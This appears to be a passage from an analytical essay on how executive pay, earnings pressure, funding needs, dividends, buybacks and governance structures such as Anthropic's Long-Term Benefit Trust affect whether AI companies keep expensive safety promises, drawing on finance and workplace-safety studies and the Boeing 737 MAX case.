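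Musk's awards pay nothing below their targets, so on their own they would give him a high break-even, as the $150 billion target does in the invented company. But he also owns a large block of SpaceX outright, and an accident would cut its value, which should bring his overall break-even closer to an ordinary shareholder's.

Sam Altman is the exception among the leaders of the big labs, because he has no direct equity in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. He would lose almost no money from either a delay or an accident, so he has no meaningful break-even, and his decisions must be explained by motives other than his shareholding. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that this "would be closer to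 true", and he also spoke of wanting to leave a mark. A rival's success could threaten both his power and his chance to leave that mark.

Altman now regrets turning down the stock, partly because people distrust a chief executive who has none. He also said that OpenAI would put its mission first even if its share price fell a lot. This can't be tested yet because OpenAI has no public share price. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, citing work on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

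The next table compares how closely several leaders' wealth follows their shareholders' wealth. Zuckerberg's figure is based on the 13.6% stake cited in Laster's ruling. The figures for bank chiefs and heads of large companies come from Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who took the large-company figure from an earlier review.

| Executive | Approximate personal loss for each $1,000 that shareholders lose |
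|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | $136 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $14 |
| Median chief of a US bank, 2006 | $10 |
| Chief executive of the invented company | $5 |
| Median chief of a large US company, 1996 | $4.36 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Almost nothing |

An executive with a high figure cares more about both rises and falls in the share price, but is not more cautious as a result. Faced with the same decision, Zuckerberg would have the same 6-point break-even as the invented company's chief executive, although his share of his company is 27 times as large.

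Less is known about the conditions on other awards at Meta and Alphabet. In Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, Noah Kaplan, a consultant at the pay advisers FW Cook, describes Meta's recent grants as extreme examples of "moonshot awards", which pay off only if a company does extraordinarily well. Pichai's $213.9 million shows how much of his wealth depends on Alphabet's share price. Reports on the two companies' awards don't mention a safety condition, though a board can consider safety when setting a bonus without announcing a formula.

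Boards that tie executive pay to AI mostly reward using and selling it. Salesforce, which sells business software, bases half of one option award on recurring revenue from two of its products and the other half on the number of tasks its AI agents complete. A safety delay would reduce both. Most of the others tie a small part of the annual bonus to AI goals, and Microsoft is unusual in linking some pay to security. Kaplan expects that AI may make long-term financial targets so hard to set that boards return to share-price targets and options. If they choose options, the example of the invented company suggests that a delay will have to reduce risk by more before executives gain from it.

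### Whether executives respond to their pay

These calculations show the direction of an executive's pay incentive, but executives may not respond to it. In the study most closely related to safety, *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) examined product recalls under 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, which make food, drink, medicines, medical devices and similar goods. For the years 2004 to 2011, they calculated the share of each executive's pay that came in stock options, averaged it over two years, and looked for recalls in the following year. They counted recalls of products that could kill or seriously injure people and of those that could cause temporary or reversible harm.

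*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), the university's announcement, reports that companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. The link was weaker for long-serving chief executives, and founders were "more or less immune". The announcement doesn't give the size of the link, which a board would need before deciding how much to change pay.

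The study does not prove that options caused the recalls. A board that wants fast growth might both pay in options and tolerate hasty production, in which case cutting the options would change little. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. Still, the result fits an earlier study from 2007, cited in NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, which found that chief executives with many options were more likely to produce big losses than big gains.

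The finding about founders matters for AI because founders run several of the leading companies. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, suggests that founders take fewer risks because they usually own many shares and feel that their reputations depend on the company. The first reason fits the arithmetic, in which shares dilute the effect of options. But a founder unaffected by options may still have a shareholder's break-even, which in the invented company is ten times too high for the public. Options have also become less common, as boards switched to restricted stock. They made up about half of chief executives' pay in the early 2000s and 16.1% at the largest US companies in 2014. Wowak and colleagues did not test whether restricted stock leads to fewer recalls.

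The date shares vest also seems to matter. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) asked whether chief executives cut investment when they are about to sell shares. They used the value of the shares and options that vested each quarter, which depends mostly on awards the board made years before. They did not use actual sales because an executive with bad news about the company might sell shares and cut investment for that reason alone. They had 26,724 observations, each covering one executive in one quarter, and compared each company with itself over time.

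When the amount vesting rose by one standard deviation, a fairly typical swing, executives sold $140,000 more in shares that quarter, or 16% of the average. Growth in spending on research, buildings and equipment fell by 0.2% of the company's assets a year. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit forecasts in those quarters, and executives tended to sell just after a forecast.

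There are more innocent explanations. The executives might have been cutting wasteful projects, but Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in costs or sales growth, which a general drive against waste might have produced. Or boards might have arranged for shares to vest when the company had few good projects to fund. But the link held when the researchers counted only awards at least two years old, and few boards can predict a weak quarter that far ahead. This evidence is indirect, however, and Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that it is hard to show that such cuts reduce a company's long-term value.

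Like research, safety testing costs money now and brings a later benefit that investors cannot easily see. An executive with a large block of shares about to vest may therefore be tempted to cut it too. However, the study did not measure safety spending, and the average effect was small, perhaps partly because executives had much more to lose later. On average, they had $785,000 vesting in a quarter and $5.7 million still unvested. Anthropic's quarterly instalments spread the temptation out, so outsiders will find it harder to spot than at a company where a whole award vests on one day.

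### Bank chiefs who lost their own money

If executives made reckless decisions mainly because their pay was poorly aligned with shareholders' interests, the companies whose leaders' financial interests were closest to shareholders' should have come through the 2008 financial crisis best. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on 95 US banks. For the end of 2006, they measured how much each chief executive would gain if the bank's share price rose 1%, then looked at the bank's results from July 2007 to December 2008.

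The banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) 10.5 points lower. The link with share returns was clear when the stake was measured in dollars, but there was no reliable link when it was measured as the percentage of the bank that the chief owned.

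Banks that relied more on options also did no worse, which seems to conflict with the study of recalls. This may be because most of the bank chiefs' options worked much like shares. Only 12% of their existing options had exercise prices above the share price at the end of 2006. A bank's losses in a crisis are also very different from a contaminated batch of food.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives took risks they mistakenly believed were good for shareholders. If the executives had known how dangerous their loans and investments were, they would probably have sold their own shares in time, but most did not. The executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, although the median loss was only $5.1 million.

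Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing view, that pay rewarded bank executives for taking excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. An executive who took large bonuses and sold shares in the good years can afford a heavy loss at the end, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz accept that executives had received a lot of cash in this way. Their results are correlations from a single crisis, so they do not show that a larger executive stake makes a bank more dangerous, but they are evidence against relying on a large stake to make it safe.

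The study measures outcomes for the banks and their shareholders, but not the costs that fell on taxpayers and borrowers. One reason outsiders bear such costs, according to earlier research that Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite, is that when the government insures a bank's deposits, shareholders can gain from risks whose worst losses fall on the insurer. A chief executive who serves those shareholders faithfully will take more of these risks. The same applies to an AI company whose accidents would mostly harm outsiders.

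A very large stake does not guarantee good judgement either. At the end of 2006, James Cayne of Bear Stearns had $1.06 billion in his bank's shares and options, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had $912 million in his. These were the two largest stakes in the study, and both banks collapsed in 2008.

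## Judging the pressure from earnings targets, dividends, buybacks and fundraising

Two executives with identical shareholdings can treat the same safety promise differently if one of them has a profit forecast to meet this month, or a bill the company can't yet pay. Safety spending is easy to cut because it costs money now, and its benefit, an avoided accident, is hard to see.

Suppose a company has a billion shares and is heading for a profit of $1.99 a share this quarter, while analysts forecast $2.00. If it cancels $20 million of outside testing, profit rises to $2.01 a share, ignoring tax. The tests would have lowered the chance of an accident costing shareholders $50 billion by 0.1 percentage points, so they were worth $50 million, well above their price. But cancelling them guarantees that the company meets the forecast, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 it does no visible harm.

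Missing a profit forecast can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below forecast. The invented chief executive from earlier owns $500 million of shares and breaks even on a delay if it cuts the chance of an accident by 6 percentage points. If the delay also makes her company miss a forecast, and this takes another 2% off the share price, the delay costs her $25 million instead of $15 million. Her break-even rises to 10 percentage points, although the model is just as safe as before.

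Outsiders seldom notice a cut in safety spending. Safety managers told Cohn and Wardlaw (*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, 2016) that companies do not generally track their total spending on safety, and described budgets as a major obstacle to their work. Serious accidents are also rare, so managers struggle to show investors what the money bought. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

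### What finance executives would give up to hit a target

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives in late 2003 what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its profit target near the end of a quarter. Of those who answered, 79.9% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% that it might delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 7.9% said it might change its accounting assumptions. One finance chief explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot readily challenge ordinary business decisions. Postponing a round of safety tests is also an ordinary business decision, so auditors could not readily challenge it.

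Executives in the survey also considered a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital costs 12%. They put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average if profit would still exactly match the analysts' forecast, and at 59% if it would fall ten cents a share short. Executives at technology companies gave a 51% chance in the second case. Of these technology executives, 90% would cut discretionary spending to meet an earnings target, compared with 79% of executives at other companies.

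About 82% of the executives Graham and colleagues questioned said that meeting earnings targets supports the share price, and 77% mentioned the reputation of management, but only 40% said that it helps employees earn bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. Much of the pressure would therefore probably remain if a board removed profit targets from its bonus plan.

The executives were answering about an imaginary quarter, and the question mentioned maintenance but not safety. They had little reason to exaggerate, though, since they were admitting to decisions that hurt their own shareholders. Of the 20 executives the researchers interviewed at length, 15 thought every company would or should make such decisions if it stayed within the accounting rules and the sacrifice was not too large.

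### Injuries at companies that only just met their forecasts

If executives cut safety to meet analysts' earnings forecasts, companies that just meet or narrowly beat those forecasts should have more accidents. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested this with US government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2011. They had 35,350 observations, each covering one workplace in one year, from 868 companies. They compared companies that met or narrowly beat the forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably.

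Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that only just met earnings expectations, according to the researchers' summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Another of their articles, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017), gives a range of 5% to 15%. If a workplace with 100 employees has four injuries a year, a 12% increase means about one more injury every two years.

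Caskey and Ozel found two likely ways that pressure to meet earnings forecasts leads to injuries. Injuries rose with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which may include training and supervision. They also rose when each employee produced more, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. The companies that beat their forecasts easily did not have the most injuries, as they should have if strong demand explained both the busy workers and the good profits.

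The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies that did a lot of work for the government, which may refuse bids from contractors with poor safety records. In each setting, somebody makes the consequences of an injury harder for managers to overlook. An AI company's large customers could do the same by asking for safety records before signing contracts.

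Attention from analysts is not harmful in itself. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak and few workers belong to a union. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may therefore both pressure managers with their forecasts and monitor them with their questions. Which effect is larger at an AI company probably depends on whether analysts ask about anything besides growth.

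### Too little cash, and too good a market

A company with no earnings forecast to meet can still cut safety because it is short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw tested this with injury records from 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 cents for each dollar of assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, so accidents probably did not drive the companies to borrow.

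The debts may not be causing the accidents, because a badly run company may have both. The researchers therefore looked at three events, unrelated to safety, that changed how much cash companies had.

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for those with profits abroad.
- From August 2007 lenders largely stopped refinancing loans, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due in the crisis.
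- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell back. Oil companies had more or less money for their other businesses as a result.

The results were broadly consistent. Injuries fell when companies received cash and rose when cash ran short, most of all at companies with large debts. A typical increase in cash flow was associated with an 8% to 12% lower injury rate. The oil test covers only 19 companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw accept that some unobserved difference could explain any one result, but to explain them all, it would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events. An earlier, smaller study found that indebted companies broke fewer safety rules, but it counted violations that inspectors caught, not injuries.

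This suggests that a rich company has less excuse for skimping on safety, but a boom gives it another reason to do so. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines how safety at US metal mines changed with world metal prices. Higher prices give a mine more money for safety, but they also make every hour of stopped production more expensive. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when prices did, so the cost of stopping outweighed the extra money. When a mine's cash increased but the price of its own output didn't change, injuries fell.

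Like the mines in a boom, leading AI companies can pay for almost any test they want, but a week's delay costs them more than ever because customers are waiting for the next model. Having enough money is therefore unlikely, on its own, to make them keep a promise to delay a release.

Lenders can add to the pressure. Many loans let the lender intervene if the borrower breaks a condition, such as a limit on debt relative to profits. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries increase after such breaches and attributes the increase to cost-cutting pressure from creditors. Data centre builders that borrow heavily could face the same pressure if AI revenue is lower than expected.

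### Dividends and buybacks

Dividends also create a commitment. Brav, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *Payout policy in the 21st century*, surveyed 384 financial executives and interviewed 23 more. Among the 166 dividend-paying companies, 94% agreed that they try to avoid reducing the dividend, the strongest agreement with any statement in the survey. To fund a profitable project, 65% would raise outside money before cutting the dividend. Some of the interviewed executives would pass up worthwhile projects to avoid a cut.

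Executives treated buybacks as optional. Only 16% of the companies that bought back shares would raise outside money to avoid reducing buybacks, and 79% decided on buybacks after settling their investment plans. A dollar of regular dividends therefore puts more pressure on other spending than a dollar of buybacks, even though critics of payouts talk mostly about buybacks. Cancelling a dividend might not help safety much, though. When Brav and colleagues asked what companies would otherwise do with the money, the most common answer was to pay off debt, which about a third chose.

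Buybacks become less optional when a forecast is close, because fewer shares mean more profit for each one. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, give an example. Analysts expect $3.00 a share from a company with a billion shares, and it is about to report $2.99. It spends $600 million buying 10 million shares at $60. It loses $5.25 million of interest after tax on that cash, so profit falls from $2.99 billion to $2.98475 billion. Divided among 990 million shares, this is

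2,984.75 ÷ 990 = $3.01 a share.

The company has beaten the forecast by earning less.

To find out how such buybacks affect a business, Almeida and colleagues examined 385,488 company-quarters between 1988 and 2010. They calculated what each company would have reported without a buyback, then compared companies that would have just missed the forecast with those that would have just met it. The two groups should be nearly identical except in their incentive to buy back shares. The chance of a buyback large enough to add a cent to earnings per share was about 3.5% for companies that would have just missed the forecast and under 1.5% for those that would have just met it.

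Over the next year, the companies that bought back shares for this reason cut investment in buildings and equipment by about 10% of its average level, jobs by 5% and research by 3%. The effect was small or absent at companies that never mentioned earnings per share in the proxy statement, which supports the view that the target caused the cuts. A board that pays bonuses on earnings per share could reasonably worry about the same behaviour.

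Shareholders did not lose on average from these buybacks, which complicates the case against them. Investors rewarded companies that used buybacks to reach the forecast as much as those that reached it without them. Companies that cut investment or jobs in the same quarter showed only small signs of harm, with their shares doing 0.23% worse on the announcement. But a follow-up paper, *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* by Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026), finds lower productivity at companies with an incentive to make such buybacks, partly because they invested less in better technology.

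The two studies show that some companies cut spending with a delayed benefit in order to return cash to shareholders, but neither measured safety. They also don't show that buybacks generally lead to such cuts, since many companies buy back shares with money they have no better use for.

### Boeing's payouts before the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing is the case that critics of payouts cite most often. Two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The company spent about $43 billion on buybacks from 2013 until it stopped them in 2019. In 2018, its operations brought in $15.3 billion in cash, of which it spent $9 billion on buybacks and $3.9 billion on dividends. It spent $3.3 billion on research and development that year. Seven weeks after the first crash, Boeing's board raised the dividend by 20% and approved up to $20 billion of further buybacks.

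Investigators found that Boeing had added software to the aircraft that could push the nose down based on a reading from one sensor, and that pilots did not know about it. Indonesian investigators also found faults in the airline's maintenance and in the repair of the sensor. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about the software.

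The commercial pressure on Boeing is also well documented. In 2020 the majority staff of the House transport committee concluded that competition with Airbus had led the company to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to play down anything new in the cockpit. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the factory urged the company to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but it refused. His warning is evidence of the pressure at Boeing, but the software flaw did not originate in the factory.

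Critics such as the economist William Lazonick go further and blame the payouts. They argue that Boeing could have spent the money on a new aircraft instead of fitting larger engines to a design from the 1960s. The timing weakens the simplest version of this argument. Boeing chose the new engines in 2011, when American Airlines was about to give Airbus a huge order and a new design would have taken years longer. Boeing had bought back almost no shares since 2008 and resumed buybacks only in 2013.

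A shortage of cash does not explain the fatal flaw either, because Boeing could have fixed it cheaply during development. The aircraft already carried two of the sensors, and Boeing's later repair made the software compare them. Boeing was protecting its schedule and its promise of minimal training.

A more careful criticism is that when a board returns 84% of operating cash to shareholders, as Boeing's did in 2018, managers may take this as a sign of what the board values and become reluctant to bring it expensive problems. This is plausible, but none of the official inquiries established it, and the same managers would have faced competition from Airbus without any buybacks. The payouts did leave Boeing with less cash in reserve. After the grounding and the start of the pandemic, it had to borrow $25 billion in a single bond sale in 2020, and heavy debt is one of the conditions under which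 Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries. Boeing has since made safety a larger part of its bonuses.

The discount to Southwest is a more useful warning than the buybacks for anyone judging an AI company. A sales contract that penalises the company for extra testing or a late release can undermine a safety promise long before any cash reaches shareholders.

### When profit and safety rose together

The deregulation of US electricity suggests that commercial pressure does not always damage safety. From the late 1990s, utilities with state-controlled prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure at the sold reactors and the others, before and after the sales. Safety did not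 get worse at the sold reactors, and on some measures it improved, even though they produced more power.

This is probably because a reactor earns nothing when a fault shuts it down, so an owner who wants more revenue also wants fewer faults. The federal nuclear regulator also kept inspectors at every plant and could still close one. The study could not test whether the chance of a meltdown changed, because meltdowns are too rare.

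Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them later at a profit. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after such funds bought companies listed on US stock markets (*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, 2021). One explanation is that managers no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, and an owner planning to sell in several years had time to benefit from safer workplaces. This explanation fits the evidence from Caskey and Ozel. The fall in injuries fits less well with the finding that debt raises injuries, and suggests that an owner's patience and attention can outweigh the effect of debt.

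The owners in both cases wanted profit as much as anyone. Whether the people in charge care about a danger seems to depend on whether it interrupts the company's earnings soon enough. Some AI failures interrupt earnings quickly. A coding assistant that deletes customers' files will lose customers within days, so its maker has every reason to fix it. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may earn money for years without incident.

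Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar distinction. He expects markets to discipline companies fairly well for small risks and for accidents that hurt their own customers, but poorly for catastrophes that hurt others. Trout's employer is in the AI insurance business and would benefit from his proposal to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, but the distinction doesn't depend on that proposal. He adds that safety research is expensive at the start, while a race for market share draws money away from it.

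### Where the pressure comes from at AI companies

Dividends are a minor burden at the large listed companies. Meta and Alphabet both began paying them in 2024, when Meta paid about $5 billion and Alphabet about $7 billion. They spent far more on buybacks that year, about $30 billion and $62 billion respectively. Computing now costs more than dividends and buybacks combined. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year and Meta up to $145 billion.

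That month The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed both companies into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to pay for new buildings and equipment. Google had already announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). If Alphabet and Meta behave like the companies Brav and colleagues surveyed, they will reduce buybacks and raise outside money before they cut the dividend. Safety teams compete with data centres for funds, but their budgets are so much smaller that cutting them would save little. The more serious risk is that a company will not want expensive new chips to sit idle while testers finish their work.

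Anthropic pays no dividend, and investors should not expect one, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Shareholders can profit only if the share price rises, so they press the company to grow. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue keeps rising fast.

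Investors' standards are correspondingly high. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. Few companies of any size have grown that fast, but Mowshowitz called it "not good growth" by Anthropic's standards, and estimated from prediction markets that the news took about 4% off the company's expected value. An executive who sees that reaction knows investors might react worse if a safety delay cut growth to 20%.

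Anthropic needs to grow to pay for the computing it has committed to buy. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion. Before the listing, the company had $131 billion on hand. Oreskovic reports that the share sale would raise about $79 billion, and that Google, Nvidia and five other partners had agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
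| Computing commitments | 800 |
| Cash before the listing | 131 |
| Shares sold in the listing | 79 |
| Shares sold to seven partners | 26 |
| Still to find | 564 |

The gap equals more than eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, not counting employee pay. The bills will not all come due at once, and Anthropic may be able to postpone or resell some of the capacity. But it has in effect promised its suppliers that it will grow several times larger, and a long pause would also put that promise at risk.

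Anthropic could easily afford a short delay. Suppose a new model would raise its revenue by 10%, or about $130 million a week. A six-week delay would then cost less than $800 million in revenue, well under 1% of the cash it held before listing. Its operations also brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. It reported a loss of $104 billion over nine months, but that came mostly from the way it accounted for notes that convert into shares. So if Anthropic skips a six-week test, fear of falling behind a rival is a better explanation than lack of money. The prospectus gives that fear some support. Mowshowitz reads it as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates the development of its own models.

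He also thinks Anthropic played down to investors both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. But the company did warn them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of damage too large for the insurance industry to cover, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Investors who bought the shares after reading this will find it hard to claim that safety spending surprised them.

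Anthropic also kept one expensive restriction while it prepared to list its shares. In February it had refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose other customers too because of the dispute, and continued to fight the label in court. The need to raise money evidently does not make a company break every promise, though keeping this one also brought Anthropic publicity that some customers may like.

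Now that its shares trade, Anthropic will face analysts' forecasts every quarter, and much of the research on earnings targets will begin to apply to it. So far, the pressure appears mild. The shares jumped 17% after the listing (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026) and rose again when the company delayed training its next model. Existing holders sold fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and the rest were new, according to Anthropic (2026), so the listing gave insiders little chance to sell. A delay that coincides with a disappointing quarter will be a better test of the pressure from shareholders.

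SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion. Its investors own a rocket business as well as xAI, so its share price is a poor guide to what they think of any decision about AI models. Being part of a larger company may shelter xAI from investor pressure after a bad quarter, but it also makes cuts to xAI's safety work harder for shareholders to notice.

OpenAI attributed its decision not to list in 2026 to safety work. A weak market does not seem to have been the reason, since technology shares were still rising towards an October record when Huamani and Chan reported the decision in September. Waiting frees OpenAI from quarterly forecasts, but also from publishing its accounts, so safety may not have been the only motive.

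Private companies still need money. According to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. It was losing about $57 million a day before financing costs and other items. Close to half of its spending went to Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder. Such a company must repeatedly persuade investors that it is growing, and a funding round can work much like a quarterly target. Lenders also matter more to private companies than to public ones. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 70% of executives at private companies said that meeting profit targets helps them keep to the conditions of their loans, against 27% at public companies.

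Raising money became harder in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% in a day. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, what they would earn from it, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. When its share price falls, a company that must sell shares to pay its bills has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Raising $50 billion means selling about 3.3% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, but 5% of one worth $1 trillion. Executives who expect to raise money soon therefore have a strong reason to avoid bad news, which might include a safety delay.

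Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that companies short of cash will cut back on safety, but the mining study suggests that slowing down costs less in a weaker market because there are fewer sales to lose. Anthropic announced its delay during the slump, though it had already received its new funding. A company with large losses and no recent fundraising would be a more informative case, and OpenAI is the obvious one to watch.

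### Figures to collect for any company

Listed US companies publish most of these figures in their quarterly and annual reports. For private companies, outsiders have to rely on leaks, lenders and the press, while investors and directors can ask the company directly.

| Figure | What should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Reported profit or revenue minus the analysts' forecast, for the last eight quarters | Results that repeatedly land exactly on the forecast or just above it |
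| Cash on hand, divided by the monthly cash loss | Less than a year's supply, or a funding round due around the next major release |
| Computing and other purchase commitments, by year | Bills that the company can pay only if revenue grows very fast |
| Debt, repayment dates and loan conditions | A large repayment due soon, or profits close to the minimum that lenders require |
| Dividends and buybacks as a share of operating cash | Payouts that continue while safety budgets fall, or bonuses based on earnings per share |
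| Expected weekly revenue from the next model | A promised delay that would cost more than the company has ever given up for safety |
| Penalties in customer contracts for late releases or extra testing | Any penalty large enough to reach the executives who decide on a release |
| Safety staff, outside testers and weeks of testing for each release | A fall just before a results announcement, a share sale or a funding round |

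## Finding out who can put safety ahead of profit

A company whose leaders own shares and whose investors want growth may still keep an expensive promise if someone else can force it to. A mission guardian is a person or body that can put a company's stated mission ahead of investors' interests. Many companies have a committee or council that sounds like one. To find out whether it has any power, an outsider can ask who appoints and removes the directors, who can block a release, and who can remove the people able to block it.

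People most often forget the last question. If a safety committee can veto any launch but the chief executive can dissolve the committee, then in practice it can block only launches the chief executive doesn't care much about.

The certificate of incorporation, which a Delaware company files with the state, usually shows who elects the directors. A listed company also explains this in its prospectus or proxy statement. Other powers may depend on private documents, such as a trust agreement, a contract with investors or a supply deal. Outsiders have reason to be wary of any power that rests on an unpublished agreement, because exceptions in the agreement could cancel the power.

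### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has separated votes from ownership more thoroughly than most companies. The table is based on the company's October 2026 filing and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. "General votes" cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
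|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

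The trust is meant to act as guardian. It has five seats, one of which was empty in late October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic describes them as "financially disinterested", so they should not lose money if the share price falls.

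None of the four made their name in AI safety research, unlike Paul Christiano, who was one of the first five trustees in 2023. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governing a company but not like an AI safety body. Trustees with other backgrounds can ask experts for advice, but they may be slower to reject an executive's assurance that a model is safe.

The right to choose a majority of the board also did not guarantee the trust a majority of the sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the seven board seats as they stood before the share sale. The trust had the right to fill four, but one of those was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative), so Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie, held the deciding vote if the two groups disagreed.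 In its filing, Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" members, which counts empty seats too.

The founders' share gives them control of general votes no matter how few ordinary shares they keep. A majority of them must agree on how to use it. If they can't, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, and only then can the public decide the result. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so no single annual election can replace the whole board.

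### Whether the trust can stop a release

Suppose Anthropic's executives plan to release a model on Friday, and on the Monday before, the trustees learn that testers have found a serious danger. The trustees can't cancel the launch directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise the board and, if it ignores them, replace the directors they chose. The new majority can then order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. All this would have to happen within four days, which would give the new directors little time to read the test results.

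*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. It can probably do so only indirectly, because directors tend to listen to whoever can dismiss them. The trust's original design also gave it advance notice of some major board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote. Early notice would help the trustees only if it covered model releases.

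The trust is better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to weaken a safety policy or keep a reckless chief executive. Long before a crisis, it can also choose directors who care about safety. Two of its appointees make up the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

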